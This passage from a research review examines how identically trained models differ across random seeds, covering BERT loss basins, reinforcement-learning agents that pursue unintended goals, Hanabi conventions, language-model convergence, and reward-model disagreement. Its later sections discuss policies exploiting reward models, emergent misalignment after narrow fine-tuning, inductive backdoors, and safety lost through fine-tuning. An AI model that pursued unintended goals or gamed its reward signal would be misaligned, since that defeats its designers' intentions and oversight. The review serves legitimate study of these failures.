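The pronoun test covers only 60 occupations, so the choice of occupations adds uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues account for this by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the occupations and recalculating the result. In one comparison, between two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns, the average correlations differed by 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 with only the seeds resampled, 0.053 with only the occupations resampled, and 0.13 with both resampled. A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have claimed a clear difference on weak evidence.

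### Separate minima in the loss

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the same fine-tuning procedure leads to such different models because the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights from which every small change increases the loss. If training is equally likely to reach many of these minima, the starting weights and the order of the examples decide which one a run reaches. A learner with stronger inductive biases would vary less from run to run. They point out that children converge on much the same grammar even though they hear very different sentences.

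Equally good solutions need not be separate minima. In the two-weight model, all the perfect fits lie on a straight line, and one can move along it from any solution to any other without increasing the error. To find out which picture fits BERT, one can take the weights A and B of two finished runs, mix them in the proportions α and 1 − α, and measure the loss L of the mixture. The barrier between the runs is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

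L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B).

In the two-weight model the barrier is zero. If two networks lie in separate basins, the mixtures between them do worse than either.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this test to the MNLI models from the 100-run experiment. They began with the five best and five worst runs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The best runs were well connected to one another, and so were the worst, but barriers separated the two groups. These barriers appear in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, on which all the models do well.

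They then measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models, and used these measurements to group the models into two clusters. The grouping did not use HANS, yet a model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs. The sharpness of the minimum, meaning how steeply the loss rises around it, predicted that accuracy much less well.

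As with Weber's networks, success on one stress test went with failure on another. Models in the larger cluster relied more on grammatical structure, so they did better when word overlap was misleading. But they tended to do worse than the others on the pairs designed to expose the constituent shortcut, which depends on recognising grammatical units.

The separate basins explain only part of the variation, because behaviour also varied gradually within each basin. Models near the edge of a cluster behaved somewhat like those in the other cluster. Juneja and colleagues also found that ordinary MNLI performance differed significantly between the clusters, though the difference was too small to stand out in the range of scores.

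A different ordering of internal units can also create barriers between networks that compute the same function. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would align the models and found that they were already aligned, though they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

They found similar clusters among models that recognise duplicate questions and models that judge whether sentences are grammatical, though outlying models were extremely rare in the grammar task. Earlier studies of image classifiers, by contrast, had generally found no barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy. The fine-tuned BiT networks still varied on low-contrast photographs, so runs may not have to end in separate basins to behave differently.

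The researchers also followed the clusters of duplicate-question models during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary moved from the cluster that relied on word overlap to the one that did not. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so longer fine-tuning would not have moved a model out of the word-overlap cluster if it was already well inside it.

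## Reinforcement-learning agents that pursue different goals after identical training

Reinforcement learning trains programs, called agents, that act over many steps. A language model that relies on word overlap gives a wrong answer to a single question, but an agent can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and chooses an action. Training adjusts its network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

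Suppose a game gives 10 points for touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end then earn the same reward in every training level. If a few levels had the coin elsewhere, their average rewards would still be almost equal, as with the rare counterexamples in MNLI. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves, more generally, that an agent can learn to pursue the unintended goal when training only approximately maximizes average reward.

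### Competence and goals

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may lose its competence, for example by getting stuck in a corner. It may also stay competent but pursue a goal its designer did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the second failure may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

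A "goal" in this sense is a summary of behaviour and implies nothing about what the agent wants. To make it precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either an agent is pursuing some reward R, or a simple "device" is following a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions. The probability of the path under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards R,

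p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d,

where η is the weight given in advance to each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

The researchers tried this calculation on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. However, the researchers scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For trained networks, they had to infer the goal from behaviour.

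### Runs that agree on an unintended goal

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates this result. The coin had some influence, because the agents missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

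An agent can fail in this way only if its competence carries over to new levels, which requires varied training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found substantial overfitting in CoinRun when agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting even with 16,000. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels.

An agent that went for the coin would also have earned full reward in CoinRun training, so CoinRun is not a case of structural failure. When a small share of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents of the same kind usually collected them. The near-optimal set therefore very probably included coin-seeking agents, but the shared inductive bias led training to a different solution.

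Even a single network can contain more than one unintended goal. The training method, PPO, uses an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Its behaviour thus fitted the goal of moving right, even though the critic's predictions fitted the goal of reaching the wall.

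In a maze game, an agent was rewarded during training for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner. That network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so describing it as having a single goal, such as reaching the corner, would be inaccurate.

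The two goals need not match perfectly in training. In another game, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

In the last of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds. If the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, then agents trained with different seeds learned the same unintended goal.

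### A thousand agents in a simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this agreement much more closely. They first noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the agent could not have chosen the red line by sight.

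They therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with no dead ends and with new objects in pure colours. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes of graphics-processor time instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents in all and tested them on more than 10 million episodes, each a single attempt at a maze.

The main experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, differing only in their random seed. Every agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. A plot shows each agent as a point, with its preference on one axis and its average episode length on the other. Preference is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a given object first. Episode length measures competence, since a trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent that moves at random needs about 96.

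An agent that pursues only one object will still sometimes step on the other along the way. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired the yellow line with an invisible object, which an agent stepped on about 20% of the time. They therefore treated a score of 80% as a full preference for one object, 50% as no preference, and 20% as a full preference for the other.

With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents were competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were equally competent but showed no preference. When tested with a green line instead of a red one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Agreement on one pair of objects is therefore weak evidence that agents share a goal.

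### The colour channels

Identically trained agents can pursue different goals because a computer stores each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and green channels. An agent can find the line using either channel, and the reward does not favour one over the other.

If an agent relies on the green channel and the background is black, a red line is invisible to it, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks to this agent exactly like the line it learned to reach, so it may well prefer that line to the gem. For an agent that relies on the red channel, the red and green lines should swap roles. The apparent choice between colour and shape would then depend largely on which channel a training run happened to use. Shape or size must still play some part, though, because the green-channel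 agent can detect both the green line and the yellow gem.

The original backgrounds had coloured textures spread unevenly over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two results became much more alike. In a direct choice between a red and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

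If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, with the first preference accounting for 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56). Random variation in testing explains little of the remaining variance, because a preference measured on 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned to look for lines and also favoured green.

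Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected the agents to share a preference, because the line appears only in the red channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

The seed also controlled more here than in most of the image and text experiments, because it set both the agent's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. The agents shared a training procedure but trained on different mazes, so the results do not show how much of the split comes from the starting weights alone. Giving every agent the same mazes would still not make their training data identical, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

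Ramanauskas and Şimşek doubt how far their results extend. Real images seldom contain pure colours that vanish entirely from a channel. The simplified maze may also be too uniform for an agent to learn a general preference, and they expect more complex agents to distinguish colour from shape more meaningfully.

### One agent in 512

Some agents in these plots lay far from all the others. To look for more of these outliers, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

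Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. An agent that relied only on the blue channel would behave this way, since yellow contains no blue, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Agent-2505 was highly competent in every test and showed no colour preference. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-channel colour.

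With 22 measurements per agent, some odd results are bound to appear by chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the researchers attributed this cycle to chance because the preferences were all close to 50%. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a strong preference measured over 1,000 levels.

The frequency is very uncertain, however, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. At a rate of 1 in 512, a study with ten seeds would have only a 2% chance of including such an agent, and a developer who trains only one agent would have no others to compare it with.

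### Goals that follow from the training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a more recent maze study, suggests that agents' goals in unfamiliar situations can be fairly orderly. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape. Twelve learned one goal, and the rest learned two, one after the other. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape absent from training, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

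They tested whether an agent's choices were consistent by giving each object a score s, with the chance of choosing A over B equal to

1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

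Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the original maze result. Both studies used PPO and convolutional networks, so this combination alone does not produce a preference for colour. Goals that agents learned in the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

Brown and Young explain the persistence with a model much like the two-weight example. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training raises both equally until the goal object is worth 1. Training on a red cross from zero makes red and cross worth 0.5 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it starts at 0.5 from its shape, so training adds 0.25 each to black and cross. Red stays at 0.5 because the second stage doesn't train it. Cross is now worth 0.75 and black 0.25, half of what black would have gained without the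 earlier training. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents.

The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others. One set of 57 parameters was fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. The model predicted the agents' choices from their training history better than random guessing and several simpler models did, even for kinds of training left out of the fit.

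Each agent had only one seed, so the study could not measure how much two runs of the same pipeline would differ. But the training history predicted the agents' behaviour well, which it could not have done if the seed had determined most of that behaviour. Brown and Young suggest that their many similar pipelines, which differ only in which colours and shapes they use, partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. The remaining prediction errors may come from the seed or from flaws in the model.

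### Similar training scores and different test scores

Reinforcement-learning researchers long judged agents by the reward they earned in training, without a separate test. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that choosing algorithms and architectures this way leads to the wrong choice for new situations. It also describes earlier maze experiments in which agents memorized the training configurations, so high training reward did not guarantee success from new starting positions. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), however, found that agents in simulated environments generalized well once training was diverse enough, though they overfitted more when the observations came from natural images.

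*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives results seed by seed for agents that must reach whatever goal they are assigned. Success in evaluation ranged from about 26% to 67%. Training success varied too, from 27% to 46% among the 16 best seeds, and the two lowest values belonged to the two seeds that did worst in evaluation. Part of the spread therefore reflects how much each agent had learned. But some seeds with nearly the same training results also differed widely:

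| Seed | Success over all of training | Success late in training | Success in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 64% |
| 5 | 37% | 48% | 39% |

These agents often fail even in training, so the results concern differences in competence rather than in goals.

Seed variation can also obscure the effect of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three seeds each. A behavioural measure called the dependence gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under one objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the other. A researcher who ran each objective once could have found the gap to be much higher under the second or slightly higher under the first. Three seeds are too few to determine which objective produces the higher gap on average.

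### Partners from other seeds

Agents trained to cooperate can fail with a new partner even when the game is unchanged. In one simple game, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, where the two players train together, each pair settles on one of the 1-point levers. Players from different pairs then match only about one time in nine. They would do better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one they could independently single out, but players trained through self-play never settle on it.

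Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Partners who train together can invent conventions for what a hint means. In one pair of separately trained agents, the first used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second treated it as an instruction to play its second card.

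Twelve agents trained with a method called SAD averaged 23.97 points when each was paired with itself and 2.52 when paired with one another. Removing the worst agent raised the score between different agents only to 3.02, so one bad run did not cause the low score.

However, the 12 agents used four network architectures, with three seeds for each, so the collapse cannot be attributed to the seed alone. The same paper also reports results for a different self-play agent paired with agents that differed from it only in seed. It scored 20.99 with them and 23.99 with itself. This three-point loss is much smaller than the collapse, and it may be smaller than usual because the researchers had selected this agent for how well it played with others.

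These agents' failure is a clear case of underspecification, since many conventions earn nearly the same score in self-play. It is not goal misgeneralization, because all of the agents were trained to get a high score. Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the card colours for each player during training, so a convention tied to one colour no longer works. It raised the average score when different SAD agents played together from 2.52 to 15.32.

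*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method in which an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed, known policy had made them. If that policy chooses at random, a hint conveys only its literal content. The paper proves that the method has a single solution for any given choice of that policy, so in principle training runs with different seeds should all reach it. Without any conventions, agents still scored 20.92 in Hanabi, about three points less than agents that used them.

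Even ordinary self-play can produce compatible agents if training rewards randomness strongly enough. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied a standard bonus for choosing actions randomly. They proved that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads every starting point to the same policy, as weight decay does in the two-weight model. In Hanabi, agents trained with the bonus from different seeds earned nearly perfect scores when playing together. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all seeds agree produced extremely poor play.

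Varying only the seed might also miss differences that would appear if separate teams wrote their own versions of a program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of the training program, trained eight seeds of each and kept the 11 versions that produced competent agents. Agents from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so changing the program added no measurable difficulty beyond changing the seed. But Other-Play is designed to suppress arbitrary conventions, and a method without that safeguard might give a different result. The scores fell into several distinct groups, so a study with only two or three seeds could miss one of them.

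### What ambiguous goals can show

In CoinRun's fixed-coin levels and the coloured mazes, two goals earn the same reward by design. Experiments in these environments show that agents can then learn an unintended goal in every run, or different goals in different runs. The experiments do not show how often two goals earn the same reward in ordinary training, and a small change to the training levels can break the tie. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to pursue the unintended goal.

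When agents trained with different random seeds pursue different goals, their choice of goal is arbitrary but not necessarily a mistake. In CoinRun, the coin is still present when the agent runs past it, so the agent clearly fails at the task its designer had in mind. In the colour and shape test, the yellow line is missing, and neither the reward nor the training levels imply that a red line is a better substitute than a yellow gem, so neither choice is wrong.

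The seed affected which of two objects the agents reached, but had little effect on whether they could navigate to one. Nearly all of the 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line could still navigate to an object in new mazes when the line was red or green, and most did so efficiently.

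## Whether larger language models diverge less

The maze agents and BERT models are small by current standards, so the differences between their runs might come from small networks and narrow training data. There is also a theoretical reason to expect larger language models to agree more. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its average loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. Models that fitted the source of their training text perfectly would therefore all give the same probabilities, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*.

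Models that fit almost perfectly must also be close to one another. If the average losses of two models exceed the lowest possible loss by at most g (in natural-logarithm units), the probabilities they give to the same set of next tokens differ on average by at most √(2g). An excess of 0.02 allows an average difference of up to 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0002 allows only 2. Like the bound on how often two accurate classifiers can disagree, this one holds only for text from the same source as the training data. Broad pretraining helps by widening that source, since a sentence pattern that almost never occurs in MNLI may be common in a few hundred billion tokens of varied text.

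### Agreement on familiar text

To see whether runs converge in practice, Fehlauer and colleagues compared five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They gave two runs the same passage s and compared the probabilities p and q that the runs assigned to each possible next token t:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(t | s) · log[p(t | s)/q(t | s)], summed over all tokens t.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities. If one run splits its probability 50–50 between two tokens and the other splits it 25–75, the divergence is 0.14. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text.

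They found four phases of training. For about the first 16 steps, every run gives all tokens nearly the same probability, and the runs differ only by random noise. Up to about step 256, the runs learn how common each token is, regardless of context, and become much more alike. They then begin to use context and diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that, runs of the larger models slowly become more alike again, and the larger the model, the faster this happens. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverge, and end training about as far apart as they began.

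The loss falls throughout training, even while the runs' predictions are diverging. The runs start with similar predictions that are far from the true probabilities, so their predictions can move apart while both get closer to those probabilities.

This measure does not cover unfamiliar inputs, because the 4,662 tokens come from a held-out part of the Pile, the text collection the models were trained on. Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases on BLiMP, which tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but ordinary English text contains plenty of evidence about basic grammar.

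Rare tokens are the closest thing to a test of unfamiliar material, and the runs differed more on them after training than before. The runs also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the" and "of". Common tokens dominate an average over ordinary text, so average agreement can improve while the runs still differ on rare words.

The models came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. All were trained on the 300-billion-token Pile. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, and the researchers call language modelling "largely stable".

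The runs agreed less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models were all choosing the same wrong answers, and then settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the runs choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Agreement stayed at this level until the end of training, so the slow reconvergence in token probabilities did not visibly carry over to the answers. Even small differences in probability can change which of two closely matched options a model chooses.

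Two of the 50 runs went wrong, with sudden spikes in the loss and lower final accuracy. Both were models with 410 million weights, the largest size. If every run were equally likely to fail, two failures would still fall in the same size group about 18% of the time, so this is little evidence that larger models fail more often. One of the failed runs is among the five that Fehlauer and colleagues compared at that size, so it affects four of their ten pairs. The successful 410-million-weight runs may therefore have converged more than the published average suggests.

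Models trained with different seeds agree most where the training data determine the answer. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) constructed 96 artificial languages and trained three small GPT-2 models on each, with about 4.1 million sentences per language. They tested 34 grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences, one correct and one altered to break a rule. Accuracy averaged 88.4% over all patterns, languages and seeds. It was 100.0% on several word-order patterns, so the seeds must have agreed almost completely on those. It was below 70% on some case-marking patterns, where we can't tell from the average whether the seeds agreed.

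The training sentences followed the rules that the test checked, whereas the examples in the earlier experiments on forming English questions were ambiguous. The agreement on word order is therefore good evidence that the seed matters little for grammar that the training data illustrate well, but not that it matters little when the data are ambiguous.

Models trained on natural text can vary a little more, even on grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pretraining seeds whose average scores on a range of tasks lay between 54.0 and 54.5. Their scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, varied by 1.6 points. The measured effect of the new training method on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one seed could have got the sign of the effect wrong.

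### Outside the training domain

Much larger differences appear when a speech model is used on a new kind of recording. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which connects a speech encoder to a language model, six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and the dropout.

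The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

The Common Voice test has 16,398 recordings, so the choice of recordings can't plausibly explain so wide a gap. The reversed ranking is less surprising. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the best of six runs on one test would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst on the other, and a ranking based on differences of 0.04 points is probably mostly noise. Still, a developer could not have used the audiobook score to avoid the worst run.

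As a share of the average error rate, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% on the easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the spread is larger on Common Voice partly because it is harder, but mostly because of the change of domain.

The seed also changed how much the model's accuracy differed between groups of speakers. On another test collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, spanned 4.68 points across seeds. The usual confidence interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of recordings but not for retraining. When the researchers enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the accuracy gap between groups became nine times narrower. The standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from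 1.273 to 1.219, as expected if the runs really differ.

A larger model showed a smaller spread, but there is too little evidence to attribute this to its size. Across three seeds of an 8-billion-weight version, error rates spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The smaller model had six runs, and the range tends to widen with more runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the Common Voice ranges imply standard deviations of about 3.4 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few runs. In both models, the runs were nearly tied on familiar recordings and clearly different on unfamiliar ones.

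More data did not reliably help either. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobook speech multiplied the seed's effect on the main fairness measure by 1.37, but adding another 500 hours of more difficult speech reduced it. Changing the seed had more effect than changing how strongly the model compressed the audio on 23 of 30 fairness comparisons at 460 hours, and on only 6 at 960 hours. These counts also depend on how much compression matters at each data size, so they do not measure the fall in the seed's own effect. The added speech was also more varied, so the experiment could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one increased the spread between seeds, although accuracy on audiobooks stayed the same.

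In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for any one token. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and repeated one configuration with three seeds.

| Seed | Average accuracy | Accuracy on logic | Answers missing the requested format | Typical length of reasoning |
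|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 152 words |

Every run reasoned in Greek, which the data specified directly because every training example in this configuration contained Greek reasoning. The length of the reasoning also varied little. The runs differed more in whether they finished with an answer in the requested form, and in how they handled logic questions with the options "true", "false" and "unknown". In one version of the model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results did not change on statements where the correct answer was "false" or "unknown".

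These runs do not meet the condition of equal accuracy, and seed 43 may have produced a worse model. With only three runs, the observed standard deviation of 4.4 points is also compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Still, a difference of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and it led them to withdraw five conclusions. Starting from a large pretrained model evidently does not guarantee that fine-tuning runs will agree.

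### Reward models and the responses they favour

Developers often train language models further with the help of a reward model, which is a network that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. If r(x, y) is its score for response y to prompt x, it predicts that people will prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

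Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. As in the two-weight model, the data do not determine that number, but a small penalty on large scores can. The penalty does not determine how the model scores kinds of response that are absent from the preference data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined whether larger language models diverge less in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each group of 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries of online posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8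 points, and the standard deviation did not exceed 1.2 points in any group.

Reward models, however, are used to find responses with high scores, and this search changes the inputs. In "best-of-n" selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. That response is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that this particular reward model overrates.

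When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked one of 16 candidate responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant, at every size. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so their choices still overlapped considerably. The model that picked a response also scored it higher than the other models did, but this would happen with any noisy scorer, because its errors affect its choice. Among the other models, those that shared the picking model's pretraining run scored the response higher than those that did not, so some of the errors must come from the pretraining run. The gap between these two groups did not disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion weights.

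Reinforcement learning makes the shift larger. The language model π learns to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training and λ determines how strongly the penalty holds it close to its starting behaviour. As training went on, reward models ranked the new summaries less and less alike. They disagreed most when λ was small and when they came from different pretraining runs. Measuring preferences on ordinary responses would not have shown this, because the unusual responses only appeared once the language model had adapted to one reward model.

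Some errors were common to all the reward models. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answers. Averaging several reward models did not remove these errors. As with the image classifiers, the runs shared many mistakes but also made some of their own.

Later work also finds that reward models built on the same pretrained model disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared a frozen copy of Google's Gemma-2B-it, and the researchers trained only the final part, which produces the score. The variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4 on each of four groups of test prompts. Reward scores have no natural unit, so this figure alone does not show how often the models would choose different responses. The researchers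 checked that the models were not merely adding different constants to the same scores. By contrast, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concerns what reward models inherit from the pretrained model they are built on, which is consistent with Eisenstein's result that pretraining has a lasting effect.

### Refusals, biases and narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on tasks that the training examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If a model can fit the insecure code in several ways that lead to different behaviour on other tasks, one might expect only some fine-tuning runs to make it broadly harmful.

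Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps. They then looked for pairs of runs where one fitted the advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on general questions. The largest difference they found was small, and it shrank further as they added test questions. Differences between the CIFAR-10 networks shrank in a similar way once Jordan allowed for the choice of test images.

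This suggests that, in that model, learning the bad advice tends to cause broad misalignment whatever path training takes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the broad solution easier to reach and more stable than one confined to the training topic. However, they varied the schedule rather than repeating one schedule with many seeds, and they could have missed a rare exception. They also compared average scores, which can hide differences in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different mixes of these behaviours.

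Minor features of the data may matter more than the path of training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to seemingly superficial properties of the fine-tuning examples. At first, a few good examples appeared to restore normal behaviour almost at once. After the researchers removed a superficial difference between the datasets without changing their meaning, the model could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A single experiment is therefore a poor guide to how a slightly different one would turn out. This sensitivity does not show that the seed matters, however, because the examples were chosen by the experiment's designer.

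Zhang and colleagues list *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, another 2025 paper by Betley's group, as a related case in which a narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data spreads more widely. As with the comparison of learning schedules, researchers need repeated runs to tell whether a surprising generalization comes from the data or from one particular run.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines a more general loss of safety after fine-tuning. It reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset, all tested on a set of harmful requests. Harmfulness rose well above that of the original model in every case, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. For a 1-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, the final harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

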